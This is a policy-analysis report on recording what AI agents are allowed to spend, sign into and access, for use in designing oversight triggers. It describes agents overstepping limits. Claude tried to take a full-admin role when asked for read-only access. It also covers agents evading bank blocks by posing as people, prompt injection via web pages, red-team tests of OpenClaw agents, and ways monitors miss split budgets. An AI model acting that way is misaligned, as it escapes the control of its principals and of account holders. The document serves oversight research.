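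In early December, American Express and OpenAI began extending ChatGPT Wallet to eligible Plus subscribers with Amex cards. Apetrei (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that the user still has to confirm each order before the agent checks out. This had changed little since September 2025, when OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT and users had to agree explicitly to each step (Fortune, 2025).

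OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases to agents within limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). A partnership with Visa could extend this beyond shopping. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's coding agents buying more inference, computing time for running AI models, within limits that the user sets. Visa and OpenAI did not yet know exactly what the service would look like for users. An agent that bought inference would be paying for the hardware that runs models like itself. Google DeepMind's 2024 threshold covered a similar ability, but in models that could obtain the hardware by themselves.

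Kaushik sees a general move from payments that a user triggers to continuous processes that follow a policy. People are going from approving individual purchases to approving limits. But the standards are ahead of at least one prominent product. AP2 has a format for delegated budgets, while ChatGPT Wallet still requires a fingerprint for each purchase. Anyone who records the deployment norm in December 2026 should list standards and product practice separately, because a published standard establishes only what agents could be permitted to do. Treating it as common practice would make the baseline too permissive.

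### Stablecoins and session budgets

Some agents pay without a card. One way is x402, an open protocol for payments between programs, introduced by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. It is named after 402, "Payment Required", a web reply code long reserved for future use. When an agent requests a paid service, the server sends back this code with a price. The agent's software signs a payment, usually in a stablecoin (a digital token that its issuer tries to keep at a fixed value, such as one dollar), and repeats the request with the payment attached.

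No person has to be involved at that point, which suits an agent that buys small amounts of data or computing time hundreds of times a day. A blockchain, which is a shared public ledger, records the transfer, and a monitor can see the amount, the time and the two addresses. The ledger entry does not by itself show who controls the addresses, what the money bought or whether anyone allowed it. Evidence of any spending limit set by the principal is usually somewhere else, for example in the agent's wallet settings.

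AP2 can supply the permission that an x402 payment lacks on its own. An earlier AP2 overview listed a sample x402 payment made with the user present, and the overview for version 0.2 lists one made by the agent while the user is away. In the second case, an inspector could compare the transfer with the signed conditions in the mandate, which isn't possible for an x402 payment without one.

AgentCore payments, an Amazon service for developers who build agents, uses session budgets to cap what an agent may spend in one session. If the cap is $20, an agent that goes wrong can lose at most $20 in that session before it has to stop. But spending across a hundred sessions could reach $2,000 without any session going over budget. To detect this, a monitor would need records showing how many sessions took place and whether the same agent or principal was behind them.

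### A $300 purchase under three permissions

Suppose the office agent needs $300 of rented computing time to sort ten years of scanned invoices. The task is routine, but a trigger on resource acquisition would cover computing power. The manager could allow the purchase in three ways.

With approval per purchase, the manager sees the supplier, number of hours and price, and confirms with a fingerprint. With a monthly cap, the manager has already allowed the agent to spend up to $1,000 in December with any of five suppliers. With an open wallet, the company has given the agent control of $5,000 in stablecoins, with no conditions.

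In AP2, the "monthly" setting for repeated payments spaces them a month apart but does not limit how much is spent in a month. To cap a month's spending, the manager would instead sign an open mandate that allows payments on demand, has a total budget of $1,000 and expires on 31 December.

| Permission | What a monitor could see | Would the purchase look like acquisition? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval per purchase | A record of approval for this computing time at this price, and a receipt that matches it | Only in the literal sense, since the agent gained computing time that a person had just approved |
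| Monthly cap | The cap, the permitted suppliers, the $300 payment and a running total, but not necessarily the reason for buying | Somewhat, since nobody approved this computing time in particular |
| Open wallet | A $300 transfer to another address, and $4,700 left | Yes, since no record connects the computing time with a task or an approval |

The agent makes the same purchase under each arrangement but gains spending power at different times. If it needs approval for every purchase, it never has money in reserve. With a cap, it gains $1,000 of spending power on 1 December. If it then buys the computing time on 20 December, a monitor that logs only purchases will record $300 and miss the earlier $1,000 gain. The open wallet would set off a fixed $1,000 trigger as soon as the company funded it, whatever the agent later bought.

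An AP2 budget counts only payments made under its own mandate, so an agent with a $1,000 mandate from each of ten managers could spend $10,000 without exceeding any of them. To track the total, a monitor would have to link all ten mandates to the same agent, which is difficult if the agent uses a different key for each.

### Proving that an agent spent too much

The three permissions differ most when the agent tries to exceed them. Suppose the manager approves $300 of computing time and the agent submits an order for $340. An AP2 mandate contains a hash of the approved order, a short code computed from the order's contents that changes if they do. The shop compares it with the hash of the $340 order, finds that they don't match and refuses the sale.

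Under the monthly cap, the agent could make three $300 purchases, totaling $900. A fourth would bring the total to $1,200, so the credentials provider should refuse to release the payment. With the open wallet, the agent could make sixteen such purchases, totaling $4,800, without exceeding any permission. The seventeenth would fail only because the wallet would have just $200 left.

Where a signed mandate exists, an inspector can prove an overspend by comparing two documents and doing a sum, without having to settle what the agent intended or what counts as a lot of money. This helps a permission-based trigger, which would otherwise depend on the principal's memory of a conversation with the agent.

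If the checks work, however, the overspend never goes through. The shop or the credentials provider returns a receipt with an error message, which a monitor that collects only completed payments will miss. The record should therefore include refusals too. Most of them will probably be harmless, because mandates expire, prices change, and fraud systems sometimes decline legitimate purchases by agents. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledged this last problem when it launched its wallet.

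A missing mandate is harder to interpret, because it could mean that an agent paid with a stolen card number or that it paid legitimately at a shop that doesn't support AP2. The open wallet gives a permission-based trigger no limit to test, so a company could keep its agents from ever setting off such a trigger by giving them more money and fewer conditions.

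## Recording which identities and accounts agents may use

An agent usually has to sign in before it can do much with money, files or other people's services, and it can use either its own account or a person's login. If the office agent opens the payroll file from its own account in the company's bookkeeping system, the log shows that the agent opened it. But if the agent signs in as the manager, the log shows the manager opening the file, and an inspector would find no sign that an agent had gained access.

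### Issuing an agent its own identity

Microsoft's Entra service controls who can sign in to an organisation's systems. Its Agent ID feature, which is generally available, gives AI agents a separate type of identity. The feature also covers agents that run on other companies' platforms, including Amazon's and Google's cloud services.

Each agent identity comes from a blueprint, a template for agents of one kind, such as purchasing assistants. The identity has a fixed ID, a display name and usually a sponsor, the person or group accountable for the agent. It has no password or key of its own. Microsoft keeps the credentials on the blueprint, which uses them on the agent's behalf. If the office ran its agent this way, access to the invoice system would work roughly as follows:

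1. An administrator adds the blueprint to the company's Entra directory and reviews the list of permissions that its agents need. The list grants nothing until the administrator consents.
2. The blueprint creates an identity for the office agent. Creating and removing agent identities is the only operation a blueprint can perform in the directory.
3. When the agent needs an invoice, its software uses the blueprint's credentials to ask Entra for an access token, a digital pass to the invoice system.
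4. Entra applies the company's access policies and either issues the token or refuses it.
5. The invoice system checks the token and lets the agent in.

The token also records on whose behalf the agent is acting. If the agent works alone, the token lists the agent as its subject. If it works for a signed-in user, the token lists the user as the subject and the agent as the "actor". An inspector can then see that the agent used the user's authority, which would be hidden if the agent had logged in with the user's password.

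Administrators can grant permissions to a single agent or let agents inherit them from their blueprint. Microsoft's inheritance settings let the administrator either list the permissions to pass on, up to 40 for each of ten applications, or pass on all the available permissions for an application, including any that the blueprint receives later. Under the second setting, if someone allows a blueprint for purchasing agents to send email as well as read it, every agent made from it can send email too. Each agent then gains a resource without taking any action and without anyone making a decision about that particular agent. A monitor that checked only permissions granted to individual agents would miss the change. Microsoft recommends starting with a short list of inherited permissions.

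Entra provides temporary access through bundles of permissions that can expire. A sponsor can let the access lapse or request an extension, which needs a new approval. An agent can also request a bundle for itself. Requests for more access are therefore routine in Entra, and a trigger that fired on every request would fire on agents working as intended.

Entra's sign-in logs show which entries come from agents, but the activity logs for Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach email, files and calendars, list agents as applications or users. Microsoft advises matching these entries against the sign-in logs. An inspector who received only the activity logs could not count the agents in them.

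Entra also flags unusual behaviour, such as a sudden rise in sign-ins, repeated failed attempts to get access, or an agent reaching outside what Microsoft calls "its established patterns". Since this last signal compares an agent with its own past, an agent whose access grew slowly might never stand out, because the baseline would shift with it. Administrators can view these detections for up to 90 days, so a yearly inspection would miss about nine months of them unless the company had saved copies.

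An administrator can revoke access by disabling one agent, by disabling a blueprint to stop every agent made from it, or by blocking all agent identities in the organisation. Microsoft warns in *Disable agent identities in your tenant* that blocking all agent identities may push teams to build agents with ordinary software accounts, which make the agents harder to tell from other programs. Some agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's own tools already lack agent identities. A halt trigger that counted only labelled agents could have the same effect, because developers could avoid it by leaving off the label.

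An agent's sponsor, the obvious person to ask whether it had permission, may not be the person who gave it. If a sponsor leaves the organisation, Entra passes the role to the sponsor's manager, who may never have approved the agent. The sponsor field might also be empty. One Microsoft guide requires at least one sponsor for each agent identity, but the company's general description says only that an identity "can have" one.

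### Recognising agents on the open web

Entra's agent identities work only inside the organisation that created them, so a shop or bank needs another way to recognise outside agents. Programs that visit websites have traditionally identified themselves with a line of text, which any other program can copy. Web Bot Auth, a standard under development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, adds a signature that is much harder to fake. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the September draft of its protocol.

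The company that runs an agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a standard address on its website. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and includes the public key's address. The receiving site fetches the public key, checks the signature and decides whether to admit the agent. It can refuse all requests from an operator it doesn't trust, regardless of what the agent says about them.

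A valid signature identifies the company that runs the agent, but it doesn't show which customer the agent is working for or what that customer allowed. It would help someone count how often agents visit a bank, but an inspector would need a second record, such as an AP2 mandate for a purchase, to find out whether a particular visit had permission. Signing is also optional for the operator, so a missing signature is as ambiguous as a missing mandate.

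### Signing in as the user

Many websites offer accounts only to people, so an agent has to use its principal's account. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened dots to ChatGPT Plus subscribers and let them sign in to websites with saved logins. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) describes the process. Each dot has its own browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. To sign in to a supported website, the dot prompts the user. A user of the password manager 1Password picks the saved login, checks the website's address and approves. The dot can then enter the account, but the AI model never receives the password.

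Hiding the password has much the same benefit as using a payment token, because the agent cannot copy it for later use. But the agent stays signed in until the session expires, and sessions carry over to future tasks, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. If the manager approves a login at the toner supplier on Monday so that the agent can check a delivery, the agent can return on Thursday to compare prices without asking again. The manager approved access to the account without limiting what the agent could use it for, whereas an AP2 mandate would have named the item and the price.

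By default, OpenAI's agent, called a dot, asks before it visits a new website, and it should ask again before it makes a payment or a booking. The user has to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password. OpenAI acknowledges that hidden instructions on a web page could still trick a dot into doing something the user did not want. The user can check an activity list to see what a dot has done, and can sign it out of a website by clearing that site's cookies in ChatGPT's settings.

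Other agents can sign in this way too. Hale (2026), in *1Password will now let AI agents log in to accounts for you*, reported on the password manager's product for agents in October. With Anthropic's Claude, 1Password also fills in one-time codes, the short numbers many websites request after a password. Websites use these codes partly to check that the account holder is present, so a site that relies on them could mistake the agent for a person. If the login belongs to a business account, an administrator may first have to turn the feature on, so the agent may need the employer's permission as well as the user's.

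Permission can also come from a default setting. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. So a company's permission for dots may mean only that no administrator has switched them off.

Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI also plans to give each dot its own email address so that users can forward messages to it. Websites often confirm new accounts by email, so an address could make it easier for an agent to open accounts in its own name. The agent would have permission to use the address, but a drafter would have to decide whether that permission covers accounts opened with it.

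### Banks refuse their customers' agents

Most banks require customers to log in themselves, so an agent that signs in with a customer's password usually breaks the bank's rules, even at the customer's request. This conflict became public in October 2026, a month after Meta unveiled Muse, its personal agent.

On 13 October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank would not let outside agents operate inside customers' accounts. He gave Muse and an agent from the startup Instinct as examples. Citigroup and Bank of America imposed similar limits. Charles Schwab, a large American broker, was also blocking agents that tried to log in for clients. On 28 October its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said Schwab might see one agent try "30, 40, 50 times" a week (Cohen, 2026, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*).

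That is a small number for a broker of Schwab's size, and Wurster took it as good news. He said few clients seemed interested in giving agents their logins. But the figure covers only one agent and counts attempts, so one client's agent could account for several attempts. It also leaves out any agents that Schwab's software mistook for people.

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cites unnamed people who said some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The evidence that agents exceeded their instructions is thin. Mills also reports that many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. Those banks would struggle to show that an agent had gone beyond its instructions.

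Part of the confusion comes from different uses of the word "rogue". Wurster used it for agents that log in on a client's behalf, most of which presumably have the client's permission. A bank executive who spoke to Mills contrasted agents that a user had authorised with agents that had "gone rogue" and got into an account. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", although Mills's sources said it had begun blocking third-party agents. Both accounts could be true if the spokesperson meant agents without a customer's permission, or if the blocks worked. Most of the agents in Schwab's figure were probably doing tasks for clients, so someone drafting a halt trigger should not read it as dozens of escaped agents a week.

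The banks' refusals are also an imperfect measure of danger. Bank executives told Mills they feared what agents might do with customers' money, a reasonable worry. But Schwab also has a commercial interest in keeping other companies' agents out. Fear of competition from Muse had sent its shares down more than 6% in one session, and it had just introduced its own AI assistant.

### Whose permission counts

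A permission-based trigger that refers to "unauthorised access" is ambiguous when the customer permits a login but the bank refuses it. The table applies four readings of the phrase to the office agent, whose manager holds the company's bank account. "Met" means the agent has met the trigger.

| What the agent does | Only the manager's permission counts | Only the bank's permission counts | Both must permit it | Either permission is enough |
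|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in with the manager's approval at a bank that bans agents | Not met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Opens a savings account without asking the manager, at a bank that lets agents do so | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Signs in with a password it found in a shared file, at a bank that bans agents | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Reads the balance through a connection that both have approved | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

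If the trigger depended on the bank's permission, false alarms would overwhelm it. If attempts counted, one agent making 30 to 50 a week at one broker would produce 1,560 to 2,600 alarms a year. Banks would also gain an odd influence over AI development, because a change to a bank's terms of service could turn thousands of routine logins into grounds for a halt. Requiring both permissions would catch more of the worrying cases but would also produce all of these false alarms.

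Counting only the manager's permission fits the idea of power-seeking better, because power-seeking also depends on what the principal wanted. This works well enough for an office agent, but less well for agents inside an AI company, where the developer is often the principal. As with the open wallet, the developer could then authorise anything its agents did, and would never have to stop training. A principal also can't grant access to someone else's property. If a company told its agent to break into a competitor's servers, the break-in should still count towards the trigger, even though the agent had its principal's permission.

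Accepting either permission would remove most of the false alarms. But the break-in would then count as authorized, and so would the unrequested savings account, since the bank did not object to it.

A drafter could avoid some of these problems by looking at what the agent does after a refusal. OpenAI advises users of its browser to try another website or open the blocked page themselves. An agent that reports the block to its user and stops has respected the bank's decision, but one that disguises itself as a person or tries a different customer's login is getting around a barrier it has just met. A trigger could therefore cover both access without the account holder's permission and any attempt to evade the account provider's refusal. The first part would cover the cases of the savings account and the password from the shared file, and the second would cover a developer's agent that bypassed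 another company's controls, even on the developer's orders.

This wording requires better records than many banks have. An inspector would need records of the refusal and the agent's next steps, and some evidence that the agent received the refusal. Repeated attempts would be ambiguous, because software often retries a failed login automatically. Web Bot Auth could help by linking the attempts to one operator, but an agent trying to deceive the bank would probably stop signing its requests.

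### Norms that differ and tighten

A norm-indexed trigger has a different difficulty, because financial companies disagree about what agents may do. In May 2026 the broker Robinhood announced that investors could connect outside agents to their accounts. These agents can trade shares and make credit card purchases without the customer approving each transaction. JPMorgan would not allow this standing permission, since it blocks outside agents from acting for its retail customers.

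Schwab allows AI agents limited access. Cohen reports that some clients trade through language models, a practice Wurster said was growing, but Schwab controls how the models connect and does not let them move money. Financial advisers who use Schwab can connect Claude with read-only access. Wurster said Schwab controls the whole experience when agents connect through an MCP server, a program that offers them tools through the Model Context Protocol. He objects to agents that log in as the client, so a record that said only "Schwab blocks AI agents" would be wrong.

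The result also depends on whose practice a drafter measures. Mills reports that most banks have authorised read-only access or are moving that way, so a survey of banks might put the norm there. A survey of agent products would suggest a looser norm, because dots and other agents can sign in with a customer's full login. If Wurster is right about his clients, a survey of customers might find that hardly any have given an agent access to their savings. An agent that used a customer's password to check a balance would therefore exceed the norm among banks, match the norm among products and be unusual among customers.

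Shops also differ in whether they let agents buy. United Airlines and Amazon block purchases by agents, while other merchants are adopting standards that allow them. OpenAI tells users that each website decides whether to admit its browser, and that a site may block an agent even if the site works normally for the user. An agent can therefore have a valid mandate, which proves that the user agreed to a purchase, even when the shop does not allow the agent to make it.

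Norms can tighten as well as loosen, although discussions of shifting baselines usually concern limits that loosen without anyone noticing. In October 2026, several large banks publicly restricted agents within a few weeks of each other. Products, however, became more permissive. Five weeks after Wurster spoke, OpenAI let dots sign in with saved passwords.

Suppose an agent had checked its user's bank balance every morning since August. In November it might be breaking a newly enforced rule without having changed its behaviour. If the trigger's level depended on how cautious banks were, the same daily check could then count as a violation. But stricter enforcement also helps monitoring, because once a bank actively blocks agents, an agent found in an account has got past a control, which was not necessarily true before.

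The October limits may not last. Several executives told Mills that they would need to find a middle ground because customers will want to use agents. Records should therefore include the company, the type of access, the permitted actions and the date. An entry such as "Schwab, advisers' connection to Claude, read-only, 28 October 2026" will remain accurate even if Schwab changes its policy. It also avoids generalizing that brokers do not let agents trade, since Robinhood already let them on that date.

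## Measuring how far system access has spread

An entry such as "Schwab, advisers' connection to Claude, read-only" records what one company allows. Establishing a deployment norm also requires knowing how many agents have that permission. Companies usually publish what their agents can reach by default but rarely how many users change the settings, so researchers have had to estimate this from public software and usage logs.

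### What agents could touch by default

Anthropic released computer use in beta in October 2024, and Fortune (2026) credits the company with pioneering the field. Claude received screenshots and could move a cursor, click and type, so in principle it could operate any program that a person could. But the developer had to supply the computer, and the agent could access only what was on that machine or what the machine could connect to.

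OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025 with its own browser in the cloud. According to VentureBeat, it could browse, fill in forms and place orders. OpenAI wanted it to ask the user before any significant step, such as submitting an order or sending an email. A Futurism article said this undermined the idea of an agent acting on a user's behalf.

Its successor, ChatGPT agent, came out in July 2025 and could also connect to a user's Gmail and GitHub accounts. OpenAI warned users that once signed in to a website, it could share files or change account settings. It still asked for confirmation before high-impact actions, and on some sites the user had to watch it work. OpenAI has since withdrawn the product, and the help page, *ChatGPT agent*, now directs users to ChatGPT Work. Pages like this change when products do, so anyone recording a norm needs to save dated copies.

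OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, runs on the user's own devices. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports that on a personal computer it can by default reach all local files, credentials and services. Every 30 minutes its software prompts the model to work through a checklist, so the agent can act without a new request. People install OpenClaw themselves and choose which company's model it uses, so no single company can count these agents or list what they can access.

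On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced dots, which it describes as "always-on agents" (*Introducing dots*). Each dot has its own cloud computer. It works in the apps its user connects, and the user defines what it may do alone, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). A dot with no connected apps therefore has a computer but no access to its user's accounts.

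Dots were off by default for large organisations at launch but are now on by default, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. A company that never opened the settings page could have gone from forbidding dots to allowing them in nine weeks. Individual users needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month, until OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan in December (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*).

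*OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) presents the December expansion as a move against Meta's Muse, another always-on agent. The banks' objections to Muse concerned customers who gave it access to their accounts, so its reach also depends partly on the access users grant. But drafters can't infer from the competition between Muse and dots that both start with the same permissions.

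Another rival, xAI's Grok Bot, shows how hard it can be to determine what a single agent can access. All the Bots on one user's account share a cloud computer, including its files, signed-in sessions and command-line credentials, according to xAI's *Use the computer and apps*. If the office manager signs one Bot in to the payroll system, every other Bot on the account gains the same access. xAI also states in *Use Grok Bot* that a Bot can read the one-time codes that websites send by email, either from a connected account or from its own inbox.

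Having access also differs from having permission to use it without asking. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says permission settings control when ChatGPT may read from an app or act in it, but do not connect the app. A user can choose the settings before connecting anything, so a monitor that checked only the settings might record permission to send email for an agent that has no email account. In offices, agents commonly have access but need approval to use it. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says workspace agents may be able to change a company's records, but by default a person must approve each change, though the agent's builder can alter that default.

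### Counting the tools on public servers

These product histories give defaults but no totals. In *How are AI agents used?* (March 2026), Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford counted the tools that developers publish for agents. The study covers MCP servers published between November 2024, when the protocol appeared, and February 2026.

Stein searched GitHub and the MCP server registry Smithery and found 73,338 candidates. Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to remove those that were not MCP servers, and kept only servers with clearly described tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.

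The model then sorted every tool by what it lets an agent do. Perception tools read information, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. If the office agent looks up an invoice, works out the total and emails it to a customer, it uses one tool of each kind. The model also sorted the servers by how much access they give. A narrow-purpose server gives access to a limited setting, such as one company's booking system, while a general-purpose server might let the agent control a whole browser or computer.

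Stein estimated use from monthly downloads on the two main registries for JavaScript and Python packages, but only 3,854 of the servers had matching download data. Among these, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads in 16 months. The rise was steeper for servers published by registered companies, from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and servers that let agents act as well as read accounted for 94% of general-purpose server downloads.

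Download counts suggest that developers mostly choose tools that change things. Among published tools, however, half only read information and 36% were action tools, so a drafter who relied on that count would conclude that agents mostly look things up. Downloads are closer to what a norm should measure, because anyone can publish a tool that nobody installs.

The number of servers able to make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, a 34-fold increase. The number of public tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period. If the total number of servers grew at about that rate, a server was no more likely to offer payments at the end of the period than at the start. The increase still matters to a bank, which will meet many more agents that can pay. But it doesn't show that the norm has loosened, because it may only reflect growth in the whole market. Stein measured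 the shift towards action tools as a share, so market growth alone can't explain it.

Stein also found that public servers can be an early sign of what products will do. A volunteer published a server for Google Calendar in December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar connection to Claude's website in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August. Someone who keeps a record of deployment norms could use this lead time to decide which permissions to start tracking.

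### Why a download is not a use

Someone who downloads a server may only be trying it out, and Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are piloting. Downloads also miss some regular use, because many people connect tools through a chatbot's menu or use a server that runs on someone else's computer, and neither needs a download. The sample also leans towards programmers, with software tools accounting for about 90% of these downloads but about 80% of recorded uses on Smithery.

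The calculation also assumes that one installation means one use of every tool on the server. The office might install an accounting server with nineteen tools for reading records and one for paying bills. The data would then show nineteen uses of perception tools and one of an action tool, even if the agent paid bills all day and never opened a record.

The data also omit private tools, which companies build to connect to their own systems and don't publish. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do. The number of tools is a lower bound, but the percentages could be too high or too low. If most private tools only look up company records, the true share of action tools is below 65%.

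These figures may also understate growth, because Stein recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, and dated the server by when it first appeared. A server that opened in January 2025 and added payments that summer could therefore be counted among the original 47, which would make the starting figure too high.

The labels are uncertain. Stein asked people with relevant expertise to check samples of the model's work and reported their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

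| Label | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Narrow or general purpose | 72% | 0.3 |
| Able to make payments | 83% | 0.42 |

Agreement on payments was the highest of the three, but its kappa is only moderate. When most servers can't make payments, raters who nearly always answer "no" will often agree even if they judge the difficult cases badly. A low error rate can also produce a large share of the labels in a rare category. If the model had wrongly given the payment label to 3% of the servers that could not pay, those mistakes would make up about a third of the 1,578 payment labels.

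The shift towards action tools is the best-supported of these results, since it is large and its labels are fairly reliable. The rise in general-purpose tools is only nine percentage points and depends on labels with what Stein calls "fair agreement". The trend could still be right if the model made the same kinds of mistake throughout. But the 50% figure does not measure how many agents can control a browser, and drafters should not present it that way in an agreement.

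Stein expects the method to become less useful. Agents increasingly help to write the tools, and the share of new servers with signs of AI assistance rose from 6% to 62% in about a year. If agents start building tools privately whenever they need them, public servers will reveal little. General-purpose tools are a more immediate problem, because one browser tool can order toner, open a bank account or rent a server, and the download data don't distinguish between these uses.

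### Instructions that tell agents not to ask

Stein suggests tracking skills instead, which are files of reusable instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) searched 1.53 million distinct English-language skills from public GitHub projects for lines that reduce human control, such as an instruction to publish a new software version "without confirmation".

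About one skill in seventeen, or roughly 88,000, contained a line that loosened oversight. In a hand-labelled sample, 70% of these lines applied in all circumstances, with no condition such as "during tests". Lines that tightened oversight were more common, though. Of the passages that matched a list of phrases about oversight, 36% tightened it and 13% loosened it. The estimate of 88,000 comes from an automated detector that found 61% of the loosening lines in a test set and was right about 70% of the lines it flagged.

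The figure of 88,000 overstates how many developers separately decided to trust agents more, because developers copy skills from one another and seldom edit the lines about oversight. Among families of near-identical skills that contain lines loosening oversight, 2.4% account for half of all the copies. One author's shortcut can therefore spread to thousands of projects and look like an industry norm.

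An instruction in a skill also isn't necessarily a permission. Suppose the office manager downloads a skill for filing invoices, and line 40 tells the agent to delete duplicates without asking. The manager may never have read that line. Sanko and Tian's data help measure how agents are told to behave, but a permission-based trigger would require data on whether the principal agreed.

### How often people let agents act unapproved

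AI companies can observe use more directly. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on its models.

People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any individual action in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though it acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more human input. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly interprets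 the data as a change in the form of oversight. In a norm record, "acts without approval" could therefore describe an agent whose user is watching or one whose user is away.

An average across all users would also depend on the mix of new and experienced users. Suppose half of all sessions come from new users, who let the agent run freely 20% of the time, and half from experienced users, who do so 40% of the time. The overall average is 30%. If new users then grow to three-quarters of sessions, the average falls to 25%, although nobody has become more cautious. Such a shift could easily happen, since the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. The record should therefore list user experience separately wherever the data allow it.

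Agents built by Anthropic's customers seemed more closely supervised. About 80% of their tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%). About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, looked irreversible.

These percentages are less certain than those for Claude Code. Claude classified the calls and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true share with a human involved is probably below 73%. Anthropic could see only individual calls and often could not tell whether an action was real. An agent that appeared to be trading cryptocurrency may have been taking part in a test. Because the company sampled calls, an agent that edits files all day counts far more than one that makes a single large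 payment.

In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped work on its own, it did so to request missing credentials, tokens or access, so such requests are routine for coding agents, as they are in Entra. Anthropic later described an internal case in which Claude went further than asking. Told to set up read-only access to billing, it tried to use a role with full administrative control, and an automated check blocked it.

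### When approving becomes a habit

That check is part of auto mode, which on 14 August 2026 became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans, including Pro and Team. Until then, Claude Code by default asked the user to approve actions. In auto mode, an AI classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most other Claude apps.

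Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had already written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A shell command is a typed instruction to the computer that can do anything from listing files to deleting them. About 5% of users allowed every command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission prompts.

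The June figure of a quarter can't be compared with February's 20% and 40% to find a trend, because it covers how sessions start, while the February figures count sessions that ran without any manual approval, broken down by the user's experience. The figures for shell rules are comparable over time, and the share of users with them was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

People approved 97% of the prompts they were still shown. Most of the commands were probably harmless, but Anthropic also tested whether people would notice a dangerous one. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped only 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

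Anthropic has a commercial reason to publish such a result, since auto mode makes its product faster to use, and the testers were not protecting their own files. But other evidence supports it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an initial sample of 94 people each used one of three permission systems. Depending on the system, they approved between 40% and 67% of the prompts they saw for actions that went beyond what the task needed. People who had written their own permission policies had the highest approval rate, although their policies had already filtered which actions they saw.

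These results mean that a high rate of human approval in a norm record does not prove that people wanted agents to have all the access they approved. Because of the change of default, many more sessions from 14 August will have run with a classifier checking actions instead of a person approving each one. If the record had only one column for "unapproved" actions, the norm would appear to have loosened sharply, even if auto mode blocks more dangerous commands than tired users did. The record should therefore distinguish approval by a person, approval by an automated check and no approval.

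### Six agents with almost unrestricted access

In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues tested what agents do with broad access when people try to cause trouble, which usage statistics do not show. They studied six OpenClaw agents, four running Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, access to the chat service Discord and its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage. The agents could run any shell command and edit their own operating instructions, and some had administrator rights. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents and tried to make them fail.

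This installation was atypical because its agents had fewer restrictions than OpenClaw's default settings impose, and the setup went against OpenClaw's advice not to expose an agent to people its owner doesn't trust. The study was designed to find failures, not to measure how often they occur, so its eleven case studies cannot supply a percentage for a norm record. They do show what some of the entries might mean in practice.

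Shapira and colleagues report several cases of uncontrolled resource consumption, agents caught in repeating loops, and denial-of-service conditions, in which a system is too overloaded or damaged to work normally. Some of this resulted from the researchers' deliberate attempts to exhaust the agents' resources, but ordinary instructions could also set off a loop. When an owner told an agent to check its email and reply where appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly because nobody had told it when to stop.

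An agent in such a loop uses a lot of computing power without trying to gain any. A trigger that measured only consumption would treat it like an agent building up a reserve, although the remedy for the loop was to reword an instruction. The norm record should therefore list what agents hold separately from what they use, because an agent with 20 gigabytes of storage has the same permission whether the disk is full or empty.

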